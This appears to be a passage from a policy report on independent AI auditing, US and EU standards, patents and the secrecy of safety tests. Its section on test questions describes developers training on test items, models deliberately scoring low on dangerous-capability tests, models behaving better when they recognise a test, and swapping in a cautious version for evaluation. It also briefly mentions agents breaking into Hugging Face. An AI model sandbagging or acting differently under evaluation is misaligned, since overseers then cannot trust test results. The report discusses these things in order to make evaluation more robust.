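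The commission might also hesitate to use the power, which Ball himself calls blunt. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large firms were left to audit most of the world's biggest companies. Three years later, American prosecutors let one of them, KPMG, avoid trial over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared another large firm would collapse. An AI verifier that had certified three of the five leading developers would be similarly hard to punish.

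Ball suggests that legislators could later judge the private bodies by results, for instance by counting the incidents that injured people or damaged property. This is reasonable for common harms such as fraud, but it fails for catastrophes, because a body whose clients together have a 1% chance of causing one each year would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. The government would have to judge the quality of the body's work by repeating a sample of it, as the independent re-checks in Gujarat did.

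To guard against capture through staff, Ball suggests making the bodies' employees sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently left the industry off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

### The state laws and the FRONTIER Act

California's governor signed a version of this model, SB 813, into law on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers reported that the bill had failed. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which omits the original bill's legal protection for developers. Under the original version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out alongside later ones, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is merely "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

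The surviving law is modest and does not require developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency has to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for removing their designation. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from a developer, as long as payment does not depend on its findings. It has to report to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

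The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know a lot about testing, and rivals may catch each other's attempts to favor their own products, but all the companies would benefit from criteria that are easy to satisfy. The number of seats each side gets will therefore matter, and the law does not set it.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the governor asked a group of experts whether California should go further and require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers.

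*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the nation. Connecticut's is arguably earlier. Its governor signed a broad AI law on 27 May, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the bill (2026) describes a pilot programme that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers. They would check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, a much narrower task than judging whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. AI Frontiers reports that certification will help a company in court but won't fully shield it.

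Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considered this the main difference between SB 315 and the transparency laws in California and New York.

The federal FRONTIER Act would combine compulsory audits with licensed verifiers. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

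The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough, which a compliance audit cannot do.

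| | Who approves verifiers | Which companies use them | What they check | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Any that choose to | The risks of an AI system | An audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case |
| Connecticut's pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Those that take part in the pilot | Compliance with state AI and privacy laws | Certification helps the company |
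| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Very large frontier developers, by law | Whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate | No protection for developers, near-immunity for verifiers |

The bill would fix several problems evaluators now have with access and editing. An IVO could ask for any unredacted records, staff or systems it reasonably needed, and would have to report any material limits on its access. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not formally edit it first. The public would get a redacted copy. If the Commerce Department or an attorney general thought the redactions went too far, the department would review them.

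An IVO that found problems with a model would recommend corrections. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who alone could then suspend the model. If an IVO recognised 60% of imminently dangerous models and the secretary acted on half of the warnings, the system would stop 30% of those models. Adding a second IVO would raise the 60% but would not make the secretary more likely to act.

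#### How easily a developer could shop for a verifier

Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the start of a competitive market in verification. Each IVO would propose its own tests and methods, and developers would choose among the licensed IVOs. The bill neither requires developers to change IVOs after a set period nor limits how often they can switch, although the Commerce Department could add such rules. The standard also leaves a lot of room for disagreement, because an IVO has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An IVO that is optimistic about medical breakthroughs could honestly approve a model that a less optimistic one would reject.

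The bill does include safeguards. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. The department could order a new assessment to check an earlier finding. Congress's auditors would report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and what threatens their independence.

An IVO would also lose its licence if safeguards it had verified proved inadequate, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This rule is better targeted than Ball's collective punishment because it penalises the verifier and not its other clients. But it could encourage IVOs to list every weakness they can think of, so that their reports cover any later failure.

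People harmed by a model could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This removes one reason for an IVO to be careful, but probably a small one, because a non-profit with a few million dollars could never pay for a catastrophe anyway. Without some protection, it might also refuse the work. The department would have to discipline IVOs mainly through its power to revoke their licences.

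#### The loss of state oversight

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risks. It would probably override the audits in Illinois. SB 813 might survive because it does not oblige developers to do anything.

Developers could reasonably object to having to satisfy fifty sets of auditors, but overriding the states would leave a single department to license every verifier. A developer that gained influence over that department would no longer have to worry about a stricter state. The bill reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general receive the reports and sue developers that break the federal rules, though the states could not set a higher standard.

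The bill would restrain the federal government too. Any official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. Such orders would expire unless the secretary renewed them with fresh findings, and courts could review final orders. The informal restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 would have had to meet these conditions if officials had justified them by such a risk.

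Making audits compulsory may limit what they achieve, even if the bill is well drafted. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. This makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. METR has had unusually close cooperation from Anthropic partly because Anthropic wanted it there, but laws are needed much more for companies that do not want scrutiny.

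### Sharing tests across countries

Governments already share some of the work of testing AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

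The network's main practical work is joint testing. In a 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Members later tested models in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. In a third exercise, they tested AI agents for leaking sensitive information, assisting fraud and carrying out cyberattacks.

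This work makes evaluators' results easier to compare and brings in skills that no single institute has. Britain's institute, for example, has few Telugu speakers to write tests. But institutes that agree on a common method may also share its blind spots. Members can reduce that risk by running a test of their own design after the common one.

The network has no treaty behind it and cannot inspect a developer, demand access to a model or block a release. When the Trump administration temporarily stopped American developers from giving Britain's institute early access to their models in 2026, the network could not help. A government that hosts most of the frontier developers can in effect decide how much access its partners get.

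Smaller countries want more influence. Jefferson Public Radio reported that nearly 30 have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluation of AI. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries could work with California and use their combined economic weight to persuade the largest developers to follow common safety guidelines. O'Shaughnessy expects an international framework to be very hard to create until the United States has its own framework.

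### One central body or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to argue that a single international body would have more political power than many small ones and could prevent contradictory rules. Governments would also need fewer staff to take part. A government with three AI specialists can follow one set of negotiations, but not a dozen.

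Their first argument against a central body is that it would take too long to set up. The talks that created the World Trade Organization lasted more than seven years, and an AI body that took as long would be writing rules for systems that nobody could have described when the talks began. Large institutions are also hard to change. A body that needs every country to join may have to settle for weak rules, while one with strict rules may lose the countries that matter most. This dilemma is less severe for frontier AI than for climate change, because an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, though it would be hard to reach.

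Cihon and colleagues also considered forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body will favor them most. In the 1980s rich countries moved negotiations over patents and copyright from the UN's intellectual property agency into trade talks, where they had more leverage over poorer countries. Several competing AI bodies would give governments, and the companies lobbying them, the same opportunity. But forum shopping can also serve the public by providing a way around a body that an industry has captured. Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design matters more than the number of bodies, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than a fragmented system because the world might be stuck with it.

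Aviation regulators share work but keep separate authority, with mixed results. They largely accept one another's certificates, so countries that relied on the judgement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) repeated its mistake about the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, however, other regulators were free to act first. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European regulator on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The European regulator then did its own review and let the aircraft return about two months after the FAA did. AI regulators could save effort by sharing test results in the same way, as long as each kept enough skilled staff to repeat a test it doubted and the legal power to block a model from its own market.

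## Open and proprietary safety standards and tests

A regulator that doubts another country's test result can repeat the test only if it can get hold of it. Tests and written standards have owners, who may sell them, license them, keep them secret or give them away. A proprietary standard is one whose owner controls who may read, use or change it. An open standard is one that anyone may read and use, and that outsiders can help to write. Many standards are open in some respects and closed in others, because "open" covers four separate permissions:

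- to help write the standard;
- to read it;
- to use it without buying a licence;
- to see the questions in the tests that go with it.

Safety standards and tests can call for different degrees of openness, as they do in driving. Officials write the rules of the road after consulting road users, and anyone may read and follow the rules without paying a royalty. But a learner who saw the exam questions in advance could pass by memorising the answers, so examiners have good reason to keep the questions secret.

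### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act states many of its duties in general terms. A company that sells AI for a high-risk use, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit, must manage risks and keep them "acceptable", but the Act does not define an acceptable risk. The European Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail. Their members are national standards organisations, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that any company following it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its way is good enough. Most companies will probably follow the standard, so the people who write it decide much of what the law means in practice.

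CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts draft each standard in working groups and try to reach consensus. The draft then goes to a public enquiry for comments, and normally to a vote of the national organisations. Commission officials attend as observers but neither draft nor vote. Four EU-funded organisations represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, also without votes. They still have some influence, since the small-business group runs the working group on risk and quality management.

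#### The evidence on industry's share

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Academics and think tanks accounted for 16%, and civil society for 9%. But in February 2026, in reply to an official inquiry that followed the group's complaint, the European Commission cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

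Both could be right, depending on how they classified consultants. If the 24 consultants in the campaign group's sample counted as independent, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%. Outsiders cannot check whether this explains the difference, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login. The campaign group's sample also missed over a quarter of JTC 21's more than 200 experts, and it may overrepresent consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn.

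Counting seats may understate the influence of the largest companies. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five did the writing. A multinational can also join the national organisation of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing seven people from different countries make much the same point in a meeting, and later realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although the rules require delegation leaders to present their national committee's agreed position.

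The best evidence about the content of the standards comes from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Large American companies wanted Europe to adopt it for the Act's rules on quality management, according to an expert who took part. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard also edited the European work on the subject. But ISO/IEC 42001 addresses risks to the organisation rather than the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the Act covers. Under the standard, a company could have weighed harm to the public against its own lost profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a different one.

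The companies' preferred text did not become the European standard, and on this point the evidence does not show capture. But the argument delayed the work by more than a year, and delay can benefit a company almost as much as a weak rule. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late. Some of the campaign group's interviewees suspected companies of causing delays on purpose, but nobody has produced evidence of it.

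Companies have packed a standards vote before. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a non-profit that writes the main American electrical code, voted on whether to allow plastic pipes to carry electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the steel companies.

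American standards bodies now have a guideline that no single interest should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. A third of the campaign group's 143 people is 47, so company employees would exceed the limit even without the consultants. JTC 21 could not currently apply such a limit, because its membership records list each expert's national organisation but not their employer.

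The campaign group wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude AI companies and their technical knowledge. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but a public register of experts' employers and consultants' clients would exclude nobody. The ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and can make only non-binding recommendations, sent the Commission her first questions on the subject in September 2025. In November 2026 she asked it to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

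#### A faster process and the first standard

Under pressure to finish, CEN and CENELEC shortened the process. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional and temporary measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in the public enquiry. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version of the standard. This weakens the enquiry, which is the stage most open to outsiders. Anyone in a member country can comment during it without joining a standards organisation, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union federation. If a patients' group spotted a gap in a draft, companies might now rely on the faulty version until the committee revised it.

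CEN and CENELEC also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group of writers. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus. A smaller group can write faster, but it also leaves a company with fewer people to persuade.

The first of the standards, EN 18286, is now in force. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had published the reference to the standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider of high-risk AI that follows EN 18286 will be presumed to have quality management that complies with the Act.

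These standards do not cover frontier models themselves, which the EU handles mainly through its code of practice. But frontier models can power high-risk systems, including some AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that industry's role in writing standards, and the discretion the Act leaves to providers, could weaken the limits on agents.

### Who may read a standard

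ISO, the international standards organisation based in Geneva, charges around 200 Swiss francs for a copy of ISO/IEC 42001. Sales help fund the staff who run committees, edit and translate drafts, and update old standards, but not the experts who write the drafts. Employers usually cover those experts' time and travel, which is one reason companies send many more people than charities do.

A price of 200 francs per standard is negligible for OpenAI, but standards often refer to other standards, and a journalist or graduate student who needed 20 would have to pay 4,000 francs. The people a standard is meant to protect may therefore be unable to find out what it requires. A ban on republishing also prevents critics from posting the full text beside their objections.

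The EU's Court of Justice ruled on public access to safety standards in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*. In 2018, two non-profits, the American Public.Resource.Org and the Irish Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to read the law that applies to them, so there was an overriding public interest in releasing the standards.

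The court did not decide whether such standards can be copyrighted, so a right to obtain a copy from the Commission is not necessarily a right to republish it. Standards with no legal effect in the EU also remain on sale as before. In late 2024, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, challenged in court the Commission's release of standards that contained their material.

The European Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards that are part of EU law, but holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only after the Commission has published the reference to it. On that reading, the public gained a right to see EN 18286 in October 2026, when it was too late to change the text. The Commission also says that releasing drafts, agendas and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures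 transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, notes that the court took no position on whether the public interest could also require access to minutes and lists of participants.

American courts have reached a similar result on different legal grounds. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that fair use allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards online for non-commercial purposes once governments had written them into law.

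If free access cuts sales, standards bodies will need other money, and the easiest source is larger fees from the companies that take part. ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, already offers its standards for free and relies heavily on fees from its members, many of them large technology companies. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission reportedly left the body out of the work on the AI Act because American and Chinese companies had come to dominate ETSI. A standard can therefore be free to read and still be written mostly by the companies it governs. Public money for editing and translation would be a better replacement for sales, at least for standards with legal force.

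### Who may use a safety method without a licence

A company may need permission to follow a standard that it can read freely, if someone has patented the method the standard requires. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. Volvo patented the design but let other carmakers use it without paying. Governments could then require such belts without giving Volvo a monopoly or a new source of income.

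Releasing the patent left competitors free to use the design, but it did not get most Americans to wear seat belts. Only about one in seven wore one as late as the early 1980s, and use rose sharply after states began to require it.

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent lawyer, invented a table saw that detects the electrical effect of skin touching the blade and stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second, so the user usually suffers a nick instead of losing a finger. Gass offered to license the invention to the big manufacturers, and when they did not take it up, he and his partners founded SawStop to make the saws themselves. In 2003 they asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to require this kind of protection on every table saw. The commission has estimated that table saw blades injure roughly 30,000 Americans a year badly enough to need treatment, including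 about 4,000 who suffer amputations.

SawStop's patents turned the debate over a proposed safety rule for saws into a debate about monopoly. When Bosch began selling a saw that protected fingers in a different way, SawStop enforced its patents, and in 2017 a federal trade agency barred imports of Bosch's saw. Manufacturers could then argue that a safety rule would force them to buy from a rival. In 2024 SawStop offered to give up an important patent if the rule took effect, but by the end of 2025 the Consumer Product Safety Commission had not adopted one. Cost was another obstacle, because the mechanism would have made the cheapest saws much more expensive.

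A patent holder can charge much more for a licence once a rule requires the patented method. Suppose a start-up patents a way to keep AI agents inside a test environment. It might charge each developer $1 million a year while developers can choose among several methods. If a law then requires the start-up's method, a developer that would lose $50 million by leaving the market might have to pay nearly that much. A regulator should therefore settle the licence terms before adopting the rule, or require a result and let developers choose how to achieve it.

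Regulators also need to ask whether anyone has applied for a relevant patent. In the 1990s California adopted rules for cleaner petrol after the oil company Unocal had shared its research with the state's air regulator. The Federal Trade Commission later alleged that Unocal had presented the research as free for anyone to use while it was seeking patents on it. In 2005 Unocal agreed to stop enforcing those patents. If the allegation was right, the company had steered a regulator towards its own product by offering technical help.

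Standards bodies commonly ask patent owners to promise licences on fair and reasonable terms, but companies often go to court over what is fair. The European Commission proposed a law on such licences and then withdrew it in July 2025, according to Capital's *Comisia Europeană, acuzată că ascunde documente legate de retragerea unei legi*. AI does not yet seem to have an equivalent of SawStop. AI researchers publish many of their safety methods, and it would help if developers followed Volvo's example by promising in advance not to enforce patents against anyone who uses a method for safety.

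#### Developers' own frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks are almost the opposite of SawStop's saw. Anyone can read OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework and copy its ideas for free, but only the company that wrote it can change it.

Persuasion was one of the four risks on which OpenAI scored o1. In April 2025 the company removed it from the risks its framework tracks and said it would handle it through other policies. It also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic later rewrote its framework to drop its pledge to pause. A developer may have sound reasons for such changes, since a threshold written for one generation of models can make little sense for the next. But the company judges those reasons itself, and it saves money if the rule is weaker.

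Separate frameworks are also hard to compare. Two developers may each rate their own model's biological risk as "high" but mean different things, so a customer cannot tell which model is safer. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. This lets outsiders see a developer weakening its framework but gives them no say in the decision.

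#### Private certification schemes

Several organisations now certify AI products or the companies that make them. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 are among the best known, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. ISO owns the text but does not issue certificates, so companies can choose among many competing certifiers. The certificate covers how a company manages AI and does not show that any particular model is safe. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties made a similar point about standards for biased data, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can tick every box "and then the harm may still be there".

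HITRUST, an American company that began in health-record security, has more control over its scheme. It writes the requirements, approves the firms that assess against them, and issues the certificates, including one for the security of AI systems that it added in late 2024. A single owner can keep assessors to a consistent standard, but nobody else can offer the same certificate at a lower price or with stricter requirements.

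The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, owns a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Anyone can read it online, and the company updates it every few months, much faster than JTC 21 could. The company also arranges insurance for agents that meet the standard, which gives it a reason to care whether they fail. But an Anthropic co-founder was among its early investors, and the company makes the final decision on what the standard requires.

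Private schemes like these are a reasonable way to try out ideas, because a bad one can fail without damaging the law. But if big customers or legislators start to demand a particular certificate, developers could not easily go elsewhere, and its owner could raise the price or relax a requirement that important clients disliked. Before a government writes a private standard into law, it should obtain the right to publish the text and to keep using the version it adopted if the owner changes the standard for the worse.

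### Who may see the test questions

Publishing an AI safety test can make it less reliable, because a developer that studies the exact questions can improve its model's score without making the model safer. Publishing a written standard doesn't create this problem. For example, a company that studies a fire-safety standard may build a safer door.

#### Published tests

Publishing a test lets anyone check the questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found errors, such as wrong or ambiguous answers, in 57% of the virology questions they analysed from MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine. A model's score on those virology questions would have been a poor measure of its knowledge of viruses, and outsiders could discover this only because the questions were public. Other evaluators can also reuse a published test,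 which helps small organisations that cannot afford to write their own.

But developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which soon includes published test questions. A model may then reproduce an answer it has seen instead of working it out. To measure this effect, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems that closely matched a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the most capable models showed little difference.

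A developer can also train on a safety test deliberately. Suppose a public test contains 1,000 dangerous requests and a model answers 50 of them. The developer trains the model to refuse those 50, and its failure rate on the test falls from 5% to zero. If the training did not carry over to other requests, the model would still answer about 5% of the dangerous requests that real users make. A developer might want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so it could train the model to get the published questions wrong. Models may also learn to recognise a familiar test and behave better during it.

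Test writers sometimes put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. This prevents accidental training on the test, but it doesn't stop a developer from doing so deliberately.

#### Withheld tests

Keeping the questions secret makes all of this harder, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the questions. Outsiders cannot check whether the answers are right, whether the questions measure what the holder claims, or whether a favoured developer has seen them. A secret virology test with as many errors as the public one could mislead governments for years.

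A secret test also becomes less secure each time it is used, because an evaluator usually sends the questions to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can record them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Its maintainers tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. A developer can promise not to keep the questions, but an evaluator has no easy way to check.

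The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing some test questions and hiding the rest. Outsiders can then judge the quality of the published questions, and memorising those does not help with the hidden ones. The Forum belongs to the developers, who might be expected to prefer tests they can see in full, so its support for hidden questions is some evidence in favour of the practice.

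#### AILuminate

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities, uses this method in AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots that it released in December 2024. The first version had about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction. Half were practice prompts, and MLCommons published about a tenth of those. It kept the other 12,000 hidden for official tests.

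AILuminate grades a chatbot mainly by comparing it with a reference made from other available models. A chatbot with less than half as many unsafe answers as the reference is "very good", and one with more than three times as many is "poor". A chatbot earns "excellent" only if fewer than 0.1% of its answers are unsafe.

Comparing a chatbot's results on the practice and hidden prompts can reveal whether its developer trained it on the practice set. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 0.5% of the practice prompts. If the two sets are equally hard, it should give unsafe answers to about 60 of the 12,000 hidden prompts. If it gave 240, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

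AI developers are among the members of MLCommons and helped design the test, so it combines open participation with secret questions. That is sensible, provided that no member company can see the hidden prompts. But the test covers much less than its list of hazards might suggest. A chatbot that refuses to describe a cyberattack in a single reply may behave quite differently as an agent working for hours on its own, as OpenAI's models were when they broke into Hugging Face.

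#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, measures mathematical ability, not safety, but it shows how a secret test can go wrong. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, announced it in November 2024 and kept nearly all of the problems unpublished so that models could not train on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%.

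Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project. It later confirmed that OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them, and had access to most of the questions and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement sooner, and that it should have pushed harder for the right to. It also said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems.

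When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and it scored about 10%. This does not prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, the two tests used different selections of problems, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing power. But learning of the funding so late gave people less reason to accept an innocent explanation.

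Epoch also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This safeguard was useful but weak because the set was so small. A model that could solve half of all such problems might easily score anywhere from 36% to 64% on 50 of them by chance, so only a very large gap between its scores on these problems and on the rest would have revealed cheating.

OpenAI had access to FrontierMath's problems, which were kept secret from the public, even though the test was meant to measure its models. Epoch's non-profit status did not prevent this, because OpenAI had commissioned the problems and owned them. The keeper of any secret test should publish who paid for it, who owns it and who has seen the questions, since this would not reveal any answers.

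#### Details that should stay secret

Some tests should stay closed even if no developer would train on them. To test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, an evaluator may need questions about the hardest steps, with correct answers. Publishing those would help people who want to make such a weapon.

Test writers have limited the release of dangerous information in different ways. In 2024 researchers led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They removed the most sensitive material, so the test measures knowledge related to building weapons without giving instructions for it. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is closer to practical laboratory work, with 322 questions about problems that arise in experiments. Expert virologists scored about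 22% on questions in their own field, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% overall. SecureBio published its method and results but not the full set of questions.

The more closely a test resembles the dangerous task, the more a government can learn from it and the more it would help an attacker. This justifies hiding the questions and answers, but rarely a model's score, the number of questions, or who paid for the test. A developer that called an embarrassing score hazardous to keep it secret would be misusing this argument. Government scientists with security clearance could review the hidden questions so that the public would not have to rely entirely on whoever keeps them.

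#### Shared software

Evaluators can share the software that runs a test without sharing the questions. Britain's AI Security Institute released such a program, Inspect, in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use or change it. An evaluator supplies the questions and a way to mark the answers. Inspect sends the questions to a model, lets it use tools in an isolated environment if the task requires them, and records what the model does.

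Two evaluators who use Inspect can run different secret questions in the same way, so a difference in their results is less likely to come from small changes in method, which altered the scores in the national institutes' joint tests. Anyone can check Inspect's code for errors, and if the British government stopped developing it, others could continue. But a hidden error would affect everyone who uses it, so evaluators should occasionally repeat an important test with other software.

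#### Testing without revealing secrets

Usually, either the evaluator gives its test questions to the developer or the developer gives its model to the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because the evaluator may need information the developer wants to keep private, such as how it trained the model, while the developer wants information the evaluator has to protect, such as the questions. They argue that most work on access has focused on developers' secrets and neglected evaluators'.

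An evaluator can show that it did not change its test after seeing the results by publishing a hash of the test beforehand. A hash is a short code that a mathematical function computes from a file, in this case the file of questions. Nobody can work out the questions from a well-made hash, but changing even one word of the file would produce a different hash. If the evaluator later shows the file to a court or a second evaluator, they can recompute the hash to confirm that nothing has changed, though this does not show that the questions were good.

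A secure enclave protects both sides during the test itself. It is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The process has four steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator inspect the program that will run the test and agree on it.
2. The chip produces a signed statement that it is running exactly that program.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
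4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the score.

Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, have tried a version of this with a small stand-in model. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from supposedly secure chips. An enclave that releases only a score also works much better for a fixed list of questions than for an open-ended investigation, in which an evaluator reads a strange answer and decides what to ask next.

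Cryptography could reduce the need to trust the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. Generating the proof takes far longer than running the model, so the method is not yet practical for a full test of a frontier model.

Evaluators also need to know that the model they tested is the one the public will use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has a reason to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more helpful one. They suggest giving each version an identification code that reveals nothing about how the model works. The code would have to be hard to fake. It could perhaps be a hash of the model's weights, computed by the enclave during the test. A regulator could then check whether the model on the developer's servers has the same hash, but only if it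 had the legal power to inspect them.
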